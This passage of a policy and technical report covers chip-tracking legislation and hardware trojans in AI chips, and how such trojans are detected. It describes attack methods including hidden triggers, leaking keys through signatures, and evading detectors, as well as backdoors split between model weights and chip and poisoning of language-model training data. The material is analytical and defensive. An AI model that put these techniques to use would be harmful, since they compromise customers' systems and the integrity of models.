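| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that can show illegal diversion | The same, in line with the Commerce Department's own recommendations |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reporting of failed checks to the government | Required | Required | Optional for the department |

The June version, set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), covers chips and servers designed or marketed for data centres. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, and the choice can differ between regions and companies:

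- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- delay measurements from a trusted landmark server
- other methods that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions applied. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

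Under this version, a chip-tracking law might not lead to any remote tracking, since the department could rely entirely on audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version for requiring only "periodic" inspections. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move or replace equipment beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is practical and the Super Micro indictment supports it.

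The bill's language on kill switches is weaker than its supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the June version contains a rule of construction, a clause on how to interpret the law, which states that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a chip work only in certain places.) The same clause covers anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware.

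This wording means Congress would not be ordering the department to require a kill switch. The wording does not forbid the department to require one under some other power, and the next lines preserve all the department's other enforcement powers under export control law. It also does not prevent a company from adding its own kill switch. A prohibition would state that the department may not require a kill switch.

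Two years after enactment, and every year for three years after that, the department would have to consider whether to improve the mechanisms. This would include examining ways to prevent unauthorised use of the chips and ways to detect smuggling. The department could then make some of these enhancements compulsory. The rule of construction would still apply to them, but it would leave the department the same discretion.

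At the start of December, all three chip measures that Congress was considering, including the Chip Security Act, were on course to be included in the final defence bill. Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, had agreed on December 3, and that the bills had undergone "minimal changes". By December 5 negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the wording on kill switches could still differ from the June version. The administration could still ask for changes too. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China had objected in July to the plan to include the measures in the defence bill.

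### The argument over backdoors

A location check is not a backdoor in the ordinary sense if the law requires it, the seller describes it and the buyer expects it, because it is not hidden. It also does not bypass the chip's security, since it uses the chip's keys for their ordinary purpose of proving the chip's identity.

Thomas and Francillon's stricter definition makes the answer less obvious, because it does not depend only on secrecy. The check has an input (the challenge), a trigger (the arrival of a valid challenge) and a payload (the signed reply), but it is a backdoor under their definition only if the reply gives whoever sent the challenge access to something privileged. The sender learns roughly where the chip is, which is sensitive for a military laboratory but hardly secret for a commercial data centre that advertises its address. The sender cannot access the customer's data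 or control the chip.

Opponents of the bill have mostly argued about what a location check would lead to. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* criticised an early version that told officials to assess further mechanisms, including some that would slow a chip down or switch it off. The rule of construction answers part of this complaint. But Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to check their licences before operating, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). A chip that won't run without a licence has a kill switch, even if the buyer knows about it. A buyer who accepts a location check now therefore has some reason to expect a request for further controls.

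The other technical objection is that any added function gives attackers a new target. The chip or its server must accept outside messages, and the code that reads them could contain mistakes. A central service also collects information that spies would want. Nvidia's service could show an intruder where more than 100,000 GPUs are and how heavily their owners use them, and the Commerce Department's record could cover every exported AI chip. These risks are real but ordinary, since data centres already run a lot of remote monitoring software. The added risk depends on the design, because a server that answers a random number with a signature has far less exposed code than one that streams detailed performance data.

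Nvidia's public objections in 2025 were to secret access and remote control. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". This is a good argument against a hidden kill switch but a poor one against a published location check, and Nvidia's own tracking software suggests the company accepts the distinction. Nvidia's comparison with the Clipper chip is partly right, since Clipper's access mechanism was also public and still turned out to be flawed. But Clipper was designed to let the government listen to phone calls, which is much more intrusive than finding out which country a chip is in.

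Trade groups quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* also warn that tracking rules would reduce exports and give Chinese competitors more of the world market. These groups have a commercial interest in fewer rules, and nobody has published evidence of how many foreign customers would switch suppliers. The loss would probably be small while Nvidia's chips are much better than the alternatives, and larger if Huawei or another supplier catches up.

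Supporters of the bill reply that everyone would know about the mechanisms and that none of them would shut down a chip. They describe the June version's requirements correctly, except when they claim that it bans kill switches. A location check could also help honest buyers. Washington now requires licences for advanced chips going to several Southeast Asian countries because it considers them likely smuggling routes. A Malaysian company that can prove its chips have not moved has a better case for getting more. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to advise Congress on whether to relax some export controls for chips with such mechanisms.

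### What a foreign buyer can check

A foreign buyer can check the agent thoroughly. Its engineers can read the code, compile their own copy instead of installing Nvidia's, and compare what the agent sends with what the code should send. They can also block all other outgoing traffic from the server. If Nvidia later added something objectionable to the agent, any competent customer could find it in the new code and warn the others.

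The rest of the system is much less open. The agent passes on answers from the GPU's firmware, and Nvidia does not publish that firmware's source code. The buyer also cannot see what Nvidia does with the data or who else can demand it. The silicon is harder still to check because the buyer has no reference design. Some engineers want to replace closed roots of trust with open designs that outsiders could inspect, but a buyer cannot retrofit one to an H200.

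A required location check could also make an existing hardware trojan easier to trigger. Many sensitive data centres block outside connections to their GPU servers, which would make it difficult for an attacker to send the trigger. With a remote location check, the data centre must regularly let in a random-looking number from a foreign server. The trojan could respond to one particular number, which the buyer could not tell from the others.

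Information could leak out in the reply as well. Common signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, and anyone who has a copy of the private key can work out that number from the signature. A rigged chip could replace the random number with 32 bytes of secret data, which is enough for an encryption key. This would be far too slow for stealing a large AI model, since sending a terabyte of model weights at one reply an hour would take more than three million years.

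A buyer could reduce these risks with a gateway, a separate computer between the GPU and the internet. The gateway could mix each incoming challenge with a random number before passing it on, then send both numbers back with the signature. The landmark server could still confirm that the reply was fresh, but nobody outside could choose the exact number that reached the chip. The chip's designer could also use a signature scheme without a random number, so that each challenge has only one valid signature, which leaves no room for hidden data. A trojan could still respond to the timing of the challenges, but that would be a much slower and less reliable way to signal it. For this to work, the regulator would have to publish the message format and let buyers use their own gateways. The June version of the bill addresses neither point.

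Buyers who distrust the chip might prefer on-site audits, which need no new code on the GPU and no messages from abroad. But they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which a government or a military contractor might find even harder to accept. The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department.

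## What could a hidden change in an AI chip do?

The evidence about what a hidden change could do comes from researchers who built hardware trojans themselves. They found that a very small change can do serious damage and still pass ordinary tests. But most of them worked with small or specialised circuits, and some of their attacks would be much harder to carry out on a data-centre GPU.

### Why tests miss a rare trigger

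A trojan's trigger can be a particular number, a sequence of events, a count of operations or a physical condition such as temperature. The payload can be tiny if it affects the right part of the chip. In many processors, changing a single bit gives an ordinary program full control of the machine.

Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64 such numbers, or about 18 billion billion, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. Ten thousand chips testing in parallel could finish in about three weeks, but if the trigger were two such numbers in a row, even that many chips could not find it in any practical amount of time.

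A trigger that is too simple can also go off by accident. Suppose the trigger is a specific 64-bit number. If the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong were all running, and each handled a billion random 64-bit numbers a second, one of them would hit the trigger about every eight and a half hours. Real data isn't random, but an attacker would still need a longer trigger to hide a trojan in a large fleet than in a single device.

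Factory tests are much less thorough than this imaginary search. Engineers generate them from the chip's design to find manufacturing defects. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) points out that gates added by a foundry are not in that design, so the tests do not target them. A test could even trigger a trojan without anyone noticing. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) observes that if the payload gives a program extra privileges that it never uses, the program runs exactly as before.

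A complex trigger is less likely to activate by chance, but it usually needs more gates, which makes it easier for an inspector to find. Becker's and Yang's groups each looked for a way to avoid this trade-off.

### Trojans with one added gate or none

Becker and colleagues changed the dopants in a few transistors without adding any circuitry. Transistors depend on dopants, which are small amounts of other elements that the manufacturer implants in the silicon. The type of dopant determines how each region conducts, so changing it could fix a signal permanently at 1 or 0. The wiring stayed the same, so ordinary photographs of the chip's layers would still match the layout.

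In one study's main example, researchers altered a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers. They fixed most of the generator's internal state, leaving only 32 bits that could vary. Someone who knew the fixed values would have to try about four billion possibilities to find a number, which a computer can do quickly. To everyone else the output looked random, because the generator encrypts its internal state to produce each number.

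The altered generator passed NIST's statistical tests for random numbers. It also passed its own self-test, which compares only a short checksum of the output with a stored value, because the researchers had chosen fixed values that gave the right checksum. The self-test could still detect ordinary manufacturing faults. This trojan is always active, so it has no trigger. As with Dual_EC_DRBG, the attacker's advantage comes from knowing a secret number.

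The same group also altered a circuit designed to hide an encryption key from anyone measuring its power use. The altered circuit still computed the same results, but its power use revealed the key to an attacker who knew what pattern to look for. The researchers tested this change using simulated power measurements.

A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that such changes can be seen, contrary to the earlier claim. A scanning electron microscope could distinguish all the dopant combinations in a chip made with an anti-copying technique that relies on the same principle. Finding dopant trojans this way still takes a lot of work, because an inspector has to strip the chip down to a deeper layer and take up to 16 times as many images as for a layer of metal wiring.

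Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan kept an elaborate trigger but made it much smaller. Trojan designers often use a digital counter, which needs many gates. The Michigan group instead used a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor and then starts to leak away. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire, so the capacitor stays almost empty. An attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor fills. The circuit then changes the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system.

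No available software could simulate the whole attack, so the group had a chip made in an older 65-nanometre process. It contained the OR1200, a simple open-source processor. The trigger needed as little as one added gate, whereas a digital version would have needed 91. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 °C to 100 °C. None of five ordinary benchmark programs set off the trigger.

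The trojan barely affected the rest of the chip. It delayed the wire's signal by about 1.2 trillionths of a second, or 0.03% of one clock cycle. Its trigger used an estimated half a microwatt at most, while the processor used between 6 and 24 milliwatts depending on the program. The researchers concluded that power or timing measurements were very unlikely to reveal it. They also thought visual inspection would fail, because the extra gate looks like the 100,000 gates around it. Someone with the original layout could still notice the extra gate, but only by checking the right part of the chip closely enough.

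Both of these attacks assume a dishonest foundry. A dishonest designer would have no need to make its changes so small.

### Attacks on AI accelerators

A backdoored AI model gives normal answers except when its input contains a particular pattern. The backdoor usually sits entirely in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, where researchers have tools to look for it. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip to evade these tools.

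The attack slightly altered the model's weights so that one to three of its artificial neurons produced unusually large values when an image contained a small square pattern. The model on its own still classified the image correctly. A trojan in the chip monitored those values and, if they were large enough, raised the score of the attacker's chosen answer. The attack therefore worked only when the altered model ran on the altered chip.

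Two scanners that look for backdoored models never flagged the altered weights. Tools that look for suspicious images did no better than guessing, even when run on the model and simulated trojan together. Retraining did not remove the backdoor either, because the model already gave the right answer for images with the pattern, leaving no errors to correct.

The study's hardware evidence is weaker. The researchers translated their circuits into gates to estimate size and power use, but did not make a chip or run any hardware tests for trojans. They argued that natural variation between chips would hide the trojan. That is plausible for most of their designs, in which the trojan added less than 0.05% to power use. In the most compact accelerator it added as much as 3.4%, which is large enough that the claim should be tested.

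*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* describes a trojan that makes a chip's arithmetic units wear out early. An adder gives the same answer for B + C as for C + B, so an attacker can swap two of its input wires without changing any result, but the swap changes which transistors spend the most time switched on. Those transistors age faster and slow down until some calculations no longer finish within a clock cycle and come out wrong.

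In simulations of one kind of 8-bit multiplier, the most affected path was 29% slower after four years than it would have been with normal ageing. In another kind, it was 48% slower. AI models running on the simulated chips stayed accurate at first, because manufacturers leave a safety margin for ageing, and then got steadily worse. According to the study, such a chip would probably pass factory tests, because its logic is correct and the delays appear only with use.

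Running the chips at a lower clock speed would be a partial remedy, though the study does not discuss it. Errors of this kind usually disappear at lower speeds because each calculation has more time to finish. An operator who recognised the problem could keep using the chips this way, which would cost money but avoid wrong results.

A corrupted design tool can also add a trojan. FINN is an open-source program that converts a trained neural network into a circuit for an FPGA, the same configurable type of chip as the ProASIC3. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered this program so that it added a trojan to the circuit while leaving the user's model unchanged. The trojan counted images and, in its most damaging form, forced the same answer for every image from the fifth on. FINN's check did not detect it because it processes one image and then resets the circuit, so the count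 never reached five.

A user who ran ten images in a row would have noticed this version immediately. The researchers chose a low count to make their experiment easy to repeat, but a real attacker could set it much higher. Of these three studies, only this one tested its trojan on a physical device.

| Study | Platform | AI models | Size of the change | Effect | Did checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
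| Amgain and colleagues | Estimates for circuits in a 45 nm process | Image classifiers, including ResNet-18 | At most 0.1% more area | Chosen wrong answer for 93–100% of images with the pattern | Model checks did not; nobody ran hardware tests |
| *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* | Simulated multipliers in a 22 nm process | Image classifiers, a graph network and BERT, a language model | Virtually no added area | Up to 64% loss of accuracy after four years; about 15% for BERT | Not tested; the results are correct at delivery |
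| Ahmed and colleagues | PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board | Two small image classifiers | At most 6.7% more logic cells | Accuracy fell from 93% and 84% to about 10%, the level of guessing | The design tool's own check did not |

BERT lost less accuracy, but this is little reassurance because it only had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative. Guessing would be right about half the time, which limits how far accuracy can fall. The researchers expected larger losses on harder language tasks. They did not test a large language model of the kind that runs in data centres.

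### What a state might want

**Stopping chips.** A kill switch can have a small payload, because a chip stops working if it loses its clock signal or its power. The trigger is harder to design. A counter needs no connection to the outside, but the attacker must set it years in advance without knowing whether it will run out in peacetime or during a crisis. Chips that run for the same number of hours would also fail at about the same time, which would look deliberate.

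A government that wants to choose when a hidden change takes effect has to get a signal to the chip. Many sensitive data centres block outside connections, although a required location check could reopen one. The signal might also arrive in ordinary data, such as a document a user gives to a chatbot, but the attacker would then have to predict how the customer's software converts that document into the numbers the chip handles. A mass shutdown would work only once, because customers would stop trusting the product afterwards.

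**Degrading results.** A hidden change that makes a chip age faster needs no signal or connection, but the attacker cannot choose which chips it affects or stop it. If Nvidia or TSMC built it into the H200, American customers' chips would fail too. This would be much less of a problem with the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

Large errors are easy to notice because companies regularly run benchmarks on their models. Small errors could waste more of a rival's time, as the fast16 malware may have done by slightly falsifying simulations of nuclear explosions. But whoever wrote fast16 knew which calculation to alter and could recognise the programs that performed it. A GPU's arithmetic circuits multiply and add in much the same way for a weather forecast and a language model, so a trojan in those circuits could easily produce random errors but would have trouble producing convincing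 ones. Engineers would treat random errors as a hardware fault and might replace the chips.

Changing a model's answers in specific situations would be more useful to an attacker than making it generally worse. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which lowers a model's abilities, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect with benchmarks. The split backdoor of Amgain and colleagues is a simple kind of subversion that requires access to both the customer's model and the chip.

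**Leaking weights or data.** A hidden change that leaks data needs a way to send it out of the data centre, and how hard this is depends heavily on the amount of data. Sending a terabyte of model weights at one megabit per second would take about three months, during which anyone monitoring the data centre's outgoing traffic might notice. But an encryption key could fit in a single message.

An attacker doesn't always need the chip to send data out. If a trojan weakens the random numbers that a chip uses to make encryption keys, as in the altered Intel design, an agency that intercepts the encrypted traffic elsewhere can decrypt it. A trojan can also leak data through the chip's power use, but someone has to be close enough to measure the power, which is difficult in a guarded building full of other machines.

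Rented chips are more exposed because a cloud company runs programs for customers it hardly knows. An attacker could rent time on a suspect machine and run the program that activates the trojan. If the trojan broke the separation between customers, the attacker could read another customer's data and download it through an ordinary account. The kind of trigger that Yang and colleagues built would suit this attack. A laboratory that runs only its own programs on its own chips would not face it.

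### From the laboratory to the data centre

A large chip helps the attacker in some ways. Yang and colleagues hid one gate among about 100,000, and an H200 has far more places to hide one. They expected a similar attack on ordinary PC and server processors to be harder to detect than their own, because a complex chip has more wires that could serve as a trigger.

They also expected it to be harder to control, because such processors have several copies of each kind of arithmetic unit and the attacker cannot be sure which copy will run the triggering program. Control is harder still on a GPU, which has thousands of arithmetic units. A trojan in one unit would affect only a small share of the calculations, while a trojan in every unit would leave more for an inspector to find.

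GPUs also run programs and models that did not exist when engineers designed the chip. Nobody who worked on the H200 could have known the weights of a model that a Chinese company trained in 2026. The accelerators in *HAMLOCK* were designed for particular models, and the attacker knows which circuit handles each neuron. Amgain and colleagues explicitly left commercial GPUs out of their study.

They suggest that, on a chip that runs many models, the attacker's software could send the altered neurons to the circuits that contain the trojan. Nvidia supplies both the GPU and much of the software that assigns work to its circuits, so a dishonest Nvidia might be able to do this. TSMC would have the chip but not the software. Either company would still have to alter the customer's weights, and a Chinese laboratory training its own model would have no reason to share them. A customer who downloads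 a model from a public website is an easier target.

Attacks that don't depend on the model are therefore the most likely to work in a data centre. Every AI model needs multiplications, power and a clock signal, and most data centres rely on encryption and on keeping users isolated from each other. A trojan that damages any of these would work whatever the customer runs. The ageing attack is one example, and according to the study it could extend to GPUs and ordinary processors. But the study's evidence comes from single multipliers in a much older manufacturing process than the H200's.

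Nobody has publicly tested a hardware trojan in a manufactured data-centre GPU. Outside researchers would find this hard because they don't have Nvidia's design, and making even one altered chip would be extremely expensive. The lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that such an attack would fail, because a designer or foundry would already have the design and the production line.

### Cheaper ways to the same end

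Nvidia could get many of the same effects from a signed firmware update. A malicious update could stop the chip, slow it down or expose data. Nvidia could send it to a single customer and withdraw it later. The company could also prepare the update after a crisis began, whereas a change to the silicon is made long before the sale.

Customers have more defences against malicious firmware than against a hidden change in the chip. They can refuse an update, keep copies of every version, compare them with other buyers' copies, and hire people to reverse-engineer the code. A foundry or an outside government would also need Nvidia's signing key to install malicious firmware. For an agency with Nvidia's help, changing the firmware would usually be better than changing the chip, except against customers who never update their firmware.

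Attackers can also corrupt the AI model without touching the chip. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow with the size of the model. They also describe how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions with the planted text.

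Poisoning a model's training documents costs almost nothing compared with altering a chip, but the attacker has to guess which documents the developer will collect and get the poisoned ones past its filters. Poisoned documents cannot by themselves shut down a data centre or send out its files, although a poisoned model that writes software could insert security holes for the attacker to use later.

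The software around a model offers more direct ways to steal data. In 2022, attackers published a fake component of PyTorch, a widely used AI programming tool, that stole users' files. Some model files can also run hidden code when a user opens them, and in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Smith and Ingram (2025) found in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that people were still uploading such models a year later.

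An attack on the hardware may not require an altered chip. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes one that uses Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads the same part of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring cells change. The researchers used it on an Nvidia A6000, an ordinary workstation GPU, running Meta's Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters, and changed one bit in the memory that stores the model's intermediate results. For several possible positions of that bit, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

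Anyone who can run a program on the right GPU could attempt this without help from Nvidia or TSMC. The H200 uses a different type of memory from the A6000, so the result may not carry over to it. Still, the result makes an altered chip look less necessary in shared data centres, where strangers' programs already run on the same machines.

A trojan in the silicon therefore makes most sense against a customer who has closed off the other routes, such as a military laboratory that trains its own models on data it has checked, never updates its firmware and keeps its machines off the internet. But that isolation would also make it hard to use a trojan that needs an outside signal or an outgoing connection. The attacker would be left mainly with trojans that act without communicating, such as one triggered by a counter or one that makes the chip age faster. The customer could not remove such a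 trojan with a software update, but might be able to keep working by running the chips more slowly or replacing them.

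## Can a chip designer check the circuit blocks it buys from others?

A chip designer can prove particular facts about a block it buys, but it can't prove that the block has no hidden function. The specification it checks against describes what the block does, but rarely lists everything the block must not do.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a designer licenses a block that guards a region of memory. The signal *valid* means that a request has arrived, and *owner* means that it comes from the customer who owns the region. The block should compute:

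allow = valid AND owner

Each request also carries a tag, a 64-bit number that the block returns with its reply so that the reply reaches the right program. A dishonest supplier picks a secret number K and delivers this instead:

allow = valid AND (owner OR tag = K)

Anyone who sends the tag K can now read the owner's memory. If the specification only requires the block to grant the owner's requests and return every tag unchanged, the altered block meets it. A careful designer would also require the block to refuse everyone else, but might not think to require that the time it takes to refuse a request not depend on what the memory contains.

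### What the buyer receives

If the block arrives as RTL, the trojan is one short condition, and an engineer who read that line would ask why a tag affects access. But a large block can have tens of thousands of lines, and the supplier could hide the comparison in code that appears to handle errors. Some suppliers also encrypt their RTL, so the buyer's design software can process it but its engineers cannot read it.

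In a netlist, the comments and most of the meaningful names are gone. The comparison with K becomes 63 two-input AND gates and some inverters, scattered among thousands of other gates. Software can still simulate and analyze the gates, but an engineer has to work out what each group is for.

A circuit block bought as a finished layout usually comes with a separate model for simulation. Testing the model doesn't verify the layout unless the buyer also extracts the circuit from the drawn shapes and compares it with the model. Sometimes the buyer gets only an outline of the block and the foundry inserts the real layout, so the buyer can't check it before manufacture.

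### Tests and rarely used logic

Designers already test every block in simulation, but random tests would almost never hit a 64-bit number like K. Coverage reports, which show which code the tests ran, are more useful. If the supplier put the trojan on its own line, the report would show that the line never ran. *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) reports that this check exposes many of the trojans in Trust-Hub, the best-known public collection. The check would miss the example if the supplier wrote the whole condition as a single expression, because the line would count as covered after the first request.

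FANCI, a tool that Columbia University researchers published in 2013, needs no tests. It looks for inputs that almost never affect the wires they feed. For each input, it estimates a control value, the share of input combinations in which flipping that input would change the wire. In the example, flipping *owner* changes *allow* about half the time. Flipping one bit of the tag changes *allow* only if the other 63 bits match K, the request is valid and the sender is not the owner, which happens in about one of every 37 billion billion combinations. The wire that carries the result of the comparison depends only on inputs that almost never affect it, so FANCI flags it.

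In a 2013 contest, university teams tried to hide backdoors from FANCI, a backdoor-detection tool, in circuits they chose themselves. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) reports that FANCI caught all the stealthy backdoors, including one that waited for a 66-bit code. It missed most of the backdoors that were often active, such as one that the reset signal switched on. Ordinary testing has a good chance of finding those, so the two methods complement each other. FANCI's own developers analysed the entries and could not finish some of the larger designs in the three days allowed.

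Zhang and colleagues then showed how to evade FANCI by spreading the trigger over several clock cycles. This works because FANCI analyses only the logic between one set of registers (the circuits that hold values from one cycle to the next) and the following set. In the memory guard, sixteen small circuits could each compare four bits of the tag and store the result. Four more would combine those results in the next cycle, and a last one would finish the comparison in the cycle after that. Each tag bit would then affect the result of its small circuit whenever the other three bits in its group match. That gives it a control value of 1/8, well above the threshold of 0.001 that FANCI's developers had suggested.

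Zhang and colleagues put trojans of this kind, each with fewer than 200 gates, into five circuits of about 10,000 to 143,000 gates. FANCI flagged none of the trojans at the suggested threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold until FANCI flagged them, it also wrongly flagged 31% to 44% of the wires. They designed ten other trojans to evade two tools that look for logic the tests never use, and both tools missed all ten.

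Analysing several clock cycles at once would reveal a comparison split across them. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of cycles, the buyer doesn't know how many cycles to include, and many legitimate signals also look weak over longer periods.

A later group of detectors measured how hard it is to set each wire to 0 or 1 from outside the circuit. On one common scale, an input scores 1, and setting an AND gate's output to 1 scores the sum of its inputs' scores plus 1, so a two-input AND gate fed directly from outside scores 3. Ignoring inverters, the first comparisons in the split trojan score 5 each, the second 21 and the last 85, if the count continues through the registers. Such detectors catch both the Trust-Hub and the DeTrust trojans, according to the abstract of a 2020 paper that set out to defeat these detectors, posted on the research website CPS-VO.

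### Following information through the block

Information-flow tracking doesn't require guessing K. The designer marks some data and tracks where its influence spreads, using an extra bit for each wire to record whether marked data may have affected it. The rules for passing on the mark depend on the type of gate. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a mark on the other input stops there.

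For the memory guard, the designer would mark the tag and simulate a stranger's request with any tag. The comparison's result depends on marked bits, so it carries a mark. The OR gate passes the mark on because *owner* is 0, and the AND gate passes it on because *valid* is 1. The mark reaches *allow*, so one ordinary refused request exposes the trojan. Splitting the comparison over several cycles wouldn't hide the trojan, because registers pass marks on too.

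The method works only if the designer thinks to check whether the tag affects access. It can also raise false alarms. For example, a circuit that computes (c AND d) AND (NOT c AND d) always outputs 0, but a mark on c can still reach the output, because the rule for the final AND gate ignores that its two inputs can never both be 1.

Some tools track only data copied from one signal to another. The example trojan uses the tag to make a decision and never copies it into *allow*. The tool described in *Qihe* (2026), which analyses code in the hardware language Verilog without running it, missed four cases in its evaluation, all of them indirect flows of this kind.

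Precise tracking is also slow. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, measured a leading method on an open-source processor core with 136,000 cells (groups of gates). The extra logic made the design almost six times as large and its simulation 144 times slower. Their alternative starts with crude rules and refines them only where they cause false alarms. Across several processor cores, it cut the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times. That makes the method more practical for a large licensed block, though an AI accelerator is many times bigger than any of these cores.

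### Proving that a block obeys a rule

A formal proof covers every possible input, while a simulation covers only the inputs someone tried. The designer writes a rule, such as "if *owner* is 0, *allow* is 0", and a program either proves it or finds a case that breaks it. For the memory guard, the program would solve the circuit as a set of equations, so its counterexample would be the secret number K.

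Another method checks for forbidden influence directly by comparing two copies of the block. The program gives both copies the same *valid* and *owner* signals but different tags, then searches for a case in which their outputs differ. *SecIC3* (2026) calls this the most precise way to check information flow. A successful proof based on marks is also reliable, but a failed one may be a false alarm.

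The main obstacle to checking a block is its size. A block with a thousand registers has more possible states than any computer could list. Proof programs reason about many states at once, but they often fail on large blocks with long sequences of operations. Designers therefore sometimes settle for a proof that covers only a fixed number of clock cycles after start-up. Such a proof could miss a trojan that counts to 2^40 before acting, an example from Waksman and colleagues. At a billion cycles per second, that count takes about 18 minutes.

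A proof also covers only the rule that was written down. If the memory guard correctly blocked unauthorized requests but the timing of its refusals revealed a bit of the owner's data, the proof about *allow* would still succeed. Zhang and colleagues suggest identifying the most valuable parts of the design, such as its encryption circuits, tracing which other circuits can influence them, and focusing the most demanding analysis there.

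### Detectors that learn from examples

A typical machine-learning detector represents a circuit as a graph of connected wires or gates and uses a neural network trained on clean and altered examples, so it needs no hand-written rules. Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind in *TROJAN-GUARD* and tested it on their own data set. It found 92.3% of the trojans, and 98.7% of its alarms were correct.

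In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model trained on RTL to convert each design into numbers, then trained a simpler classifier on those numbers. They started with about 4,000 small clean designs and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, write four trojaned versions of each. They removed comments and variable names that would have given the trojans away. The table shows the results on 4,407 test designs. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found.

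| Detector | Accuracy | F1, trojaned designs | F1, clean designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ, a graph network | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| TrojanSAINT, a graph network | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, simply asked | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Xiao and colleagues, best version | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Calling every design trojaned (calculated) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |

The last row is included because about 80% of the designs contained trojans, so a detector that always raised the alarm would have matched TrojanSAINT on the first two measures. The score of 0.99 is stronger evidence, but it would mean much less on a real chip. The published figures imply that the best version wrongly flagged roughly 4% of clean designs. At that rate, a chip with 10,000 modules and one trojan would produce about 400 false alarms.

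The test may also have been too easy. Xiao and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but they do not say whether they kept all versions of each design in the same set. If not, the classifier could have trained on near-copies of the test circuits. One model also wrote all the trojans, so the classifier may have learned patterns specific to that model. The study's most useful result is probably its ranking of suspicious lines, which consistently placed the real trojan lines in the top 3% to 5%. An engineer could read the top-ranked lines first.

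### Why small test circuits flatter the detectors

The designs in public collections such as Trust-Hub have at most tens of thousands of gates, while commercial netlists can have tens or hundreds of millions. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, tested how detectors perform when they move from the small designs to large ones. They took seven designs, the largest with 1.8 million wires and 9.7 million connections, and inserted harmless patterns that resemble trojans into parts of the circuit where signals rarely change. A program chose the positions, and a language model wrote the templates for the patterns.

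Three detectors trained on Trust-Hub then searched the large designs. HW2VEC, a graph network, could not process the four largest. Even on the second design, it was no better than chance at spotting the rarest wires. Netwise processed all seven but became less sensitive on the four largest. NetVGE did best, with 49% to 70% accuracy. It highlighted areas near the triggers but did not pinpoint them. Members of the research group that ran the study had developed both Netwise and NetVGE, so the study was unlikely to be biased against them. The abstract's conclusion that the detectors failed is a little harsh on NetVGE, but none of the three performed well enough for a designer to rely on.

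Small collections make detectors look better than they are, partly because a detector raises fewer false alarms on a small circuit. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of wires, an engineer has 50 to check in a circuit with 5,000 wires and 100,000 in one with ten million. A trojan also makes up a much smaller share of a large design. Zhang and colleagues' trojan was 1.4% of their smallest circuit and 0.13% of their largest, and it would be about 0.002% of a netlist with ten million gates.

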